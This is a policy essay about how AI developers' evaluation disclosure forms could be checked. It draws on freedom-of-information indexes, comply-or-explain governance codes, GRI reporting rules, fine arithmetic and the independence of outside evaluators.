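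### Was "withheld" justified?

A "withheld" entry is easier to check because the developer has admitted that a document exists. But the people who object to the secrecy haven't seen it, a problem American courts have also had to deal with in freedom of information cases.

*Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) began when the government refused to give Robert Vaughn, a law professor, reports he had requested on how federal agencies managed their staff. It claimed in general terms that the reports were legally exempt from disclosure. A federal appeals court observed that Vaughn could not argue effectively about documents he had never seen, and that judges could not be expected to search through masses of documents for him. It required the government to itemise what it was withholding and tie each claimed exemption to a particular part of the documents. Lawyers call this itemised list a Vaughn index. The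 requester can use it to dispute individual items, and the judge can read the disputed ones in private.

An index for Larch 4's withheld biology result might look like this:

| Item | Length | Reason for withholding | What a reviewer might decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with working laboratory steps | 14 pages | Could help someone make a weapon | Keep secret |
| Overall score and comparison with experts | Half a page | Could help someone make a weapon | Publish, or explain how a bare score would help |
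| Names of the outside biologists | 1 page | Privacy | Keep secret, but publish their qualifications |
| Memo on whether to delay the release | 3 pages | Commercially sensitive | Publish the safety findings and remove the sales forecasts |

Without the index, a developer could withhold the other four and a half pages along with the 14 dangerous ones. A developer could still leave an item off the index, so the reviewer needs the full evaluation file, not only the documents the developer lists. The index can also reveal too much, for example if an item's title names a particular virus. The reviewer could then hold a fuller version and publish a vaguer one.

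### Who could check an AI form now

Several bodies could already do parts of this work, although nobody has given any of them the job of checking a complete form.

| Entry | What to compare it with | Who could look today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Transcripts and raw scores | The EU's AI Office, or evaluators working inside the company | Small samples can miss rare failures |
| Inconclusive | The score, and what the testers had said would settle the question | Any reader, if the developer publishes both | Testers seldom publish their criteria beforehand |
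| Not tested | Test plans, contracts, logs and staff accounts | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Their scope may exclude the domain |
| Relied on an earlier model's result | The earlier model report | Any reader | Outsiders can't see everything that changed since |
| Withheld | The full text | The AI Office, or an evaluator or institute that holds the text | The AI Office need not tell the public what it concludes |
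| Not applicable | The model itself | Any user, after release | Too late to affect the release decision |

The AI Office has the strongest legal position because it receives unredacted reports and can demand more information. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have the closest view, though earlier visits were short. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to address questions and limitations in their draft reports. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in September, the heads of Microsoft and xAI had expressed general support for embedded assessments but had not made the same commitment. At most companies, then, no outsider could check the logs to see whether a manipulation test had been run.

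An evaluator that finds a false entry also needs somewhere to report it. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if the problem remains, and in exceptional cases to the government. The developer might still decline to correct its form. The COMPare team had the same problem with journals, which decided whether to print letters about their own articles. Whoever hosts the AI forms should therefore print a formal challenge and the developer's reply beside the disputed row, rather than let the developer decide whether the challenge appears.

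### True entries that tell readers nothing

Checking for lies won't help if a developer truthfully writes "not tested: limited resources" in row after row. Britain has long experience with such reasons in company law. Large companies listed in London follow a code on how to run their boards, including how many directors should be independent. They may depart from most of its provisions if they explain why, an arrangement known as "comply or explain".

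Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the corporate governance code rose, but companies that departed from it frequently gave standard explanations that any company could have used. In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the rest, including those that followed it mechanically. It would therefore also be a mistake to penalize every AI developer that reports not testing a domain. A developer with a specific reason for not testing may be more careful than one that ran a poor test to avoid giving a reason.

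The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which publishes widely used standards for companies' reports on their social and environmental effects, lets a company leave out required information for only four reasons: it isn't applicable, the law forbids disclosure, it is confidential, or it is unavailable or incomplete. A company that gives the last reason must also describe what it is doing to get the information and how long it expects to take. The AI form could borrow this rule by requiring a date for the missing test. The date would give readers a claim to check, since "Not tested: no time, due 1 March" turns out to be false if the test hasn't been done by then.

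A report can satisfy rules like these and still mislead. Under an earlier version of the GRI guidelines, a company could earn an A by responding to every core indicator, either with information or with a reason for leaving it out. A plus sign meant that an outsider had provided assurance. In *Sustainability Reports as Simulacra?*, Boiral (2013) compared 23 reports from energy and mining companies, all graded A or A+, with information from other sources. The reports left out 90% of the significant negative events he found. The grade measured whether companies had responded to every indicator, which they could do without mentioning, say, a fatal accident or a court case.

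Reuel and colleagues worry that the same thing could happen with their own completeness score, and that developers could present a high score as evidence of good testing, which they call "safetywashing." The score measures only how thoroughly somebody documented the test. In their data, the documentation for MMLU-Pro, a popular test of general knowledge and reasoning, filled 26 of 28 fields, yet 98% of the 5,079 published results on it lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues decided not to award grades or pass marks, but admit that they can't fully prevent the misreading.

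Larch 4 would score 8 out of 8 for completeness even though three domains were untested and only one had a full result. Publishers of these forms would do better to count each kind of entry separately, so that a headline about Larch 4 would read "one result, three domains untested".

Stock reasons are easier to spot when someone reads several forms together. A developer that writes "no time" beside automated research for one model may really have been short of time, but one that writes it for four models in a row has decided not to test. A reviewer could check for a weak test by running it on an older model already known to have the dangerous ability. If a chemistry test finds nothing wrong with that model, it can't provide much reassurance about a new one. "Not applicable" needs a stricter rule because it is the most comfortable entry to write. It is easy to confirm that a text-only model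 can't produce an audio file, but much harder to show that a coding model can't manipulate people. The coding model's developer should have to write "not tested: judged irrelevant" and defend the judgement.

### How much a lie would have to cost

The penalties in force differ enormously. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer has a 10% chance of being caught and always pays the maximum, a false entry costs it $100,000 on average:

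expected cost = chance of detection × fine = 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

If an honest entry would delay a profitable model by two weeks and cost the developer 20 million in lost sales, the fine would not deter a developer that cared only about money, even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. The table treats a dollar and a euro as equal for simplicity.

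| Maximum fine | Expected cost with a 10% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to outweigh a gain of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | $100,000 | No chance is high enough |
| €15 million (EU, turnover up to €500 million) | €1.5 million | No chance is high enough |
| €300 million (EU, turnover of €10 billion) | €30 million | About 7% |

A 10% chance of detecting a false entry seems a reasonable target. If developers release 30 major models a year and each report has eight rows, inspectors could reach 10% by choosing 24 of the 240 entries at random and investigating them thoroughly. That assumes a thorough investigation always exposes a lie, which is optimistic, particularly for entries marked "not tested". But the risk accumulates for a developer that keeps lying. If it makes one false entry in each of seven models' reports, its chance of being caught at least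 once is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

Enforcement is likely to be weaker than detection. The FDA knows of thousands of trials with missing results and can fine their sponsors millions of dollars, but its public list shows no fines. If the EU punished only one in five of the false entries it discovered, the expected cost in the table's last row would fall from €30 million to €6 million, well below the gain. A regulator may deter more lies by consistently imposing smaller penalties than by having a huge one it never uses.

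A false entry can damage a developer's reputation as well as lead to fines. Customers, investors and staff may forgive a company for leaving the manipulation domain out of a report, but a signed entry that reads "not tested" is much harder to explain if the test took place. The form makes hiding a result riskier because the developer has to lie to do it. However, very heavy penalties for false entries could make developers prefer vague ones such as "inconclusive", which are hard to prove false.

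### Evaluators who fear losing access

An outside evaluator has less reason to lie than the developer, but it may want to be invited back. A compulsory row helps it resist a developer that wants a subject dropped, but helps much less when it has to decide how to describe a bad result.

Suppose the evaluator finds that a model changed twice as many minds as a trained human persuader, and sends the developer a draft entry saying so. The developer replies that the volunteers were mostly students, that the political question was unusual, and that "inconclusive" would be fairer. Each point may have some merit. An evaluator with no other clients could accept all of them without feeling that it had hidden anything. Readers would then see no gap in the final form.

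It is still useful to let the developer comment, because outsiders make mistakes about systems they have known for only a few days. Charnock and colleagues would let developers correct factual errors while the evaluator keeps control of the text. They also want to rule out payments that depend on the outcome and to protect evaluators from being sued for work within the agreed scope, since evaluators who fear a lawsuit may also soften their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues add standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

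If a developer knows that every tested domain will need a frank entry, it may leave manipulation out of the evaluation contract. The evaluator can then truthfully write "not tested: out of scope". Publishing who set the scope lets readers see that the developer made this choice, but an evaluator that wants the work may not object to it.

Nobody has tested whether requiring an entry for every risk domain makes evaluators more candid. The requirement seems likely to reduce omissions more than it reduces the softening of findings, which is another reason to require the score and the human comparison beside every verdict.

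The evaluator could also deposit its draft entry with a third party, such as a government institute, before the developer sees it. If the final version changed the type of entry or the main number, the third party would publish the original along with the reason for the change. This would make it easier for evaluators to refuse bad suggestions from developers while still accepting good ones. Depositing the draft would not help if the evaluator had softened it before anyone asked.
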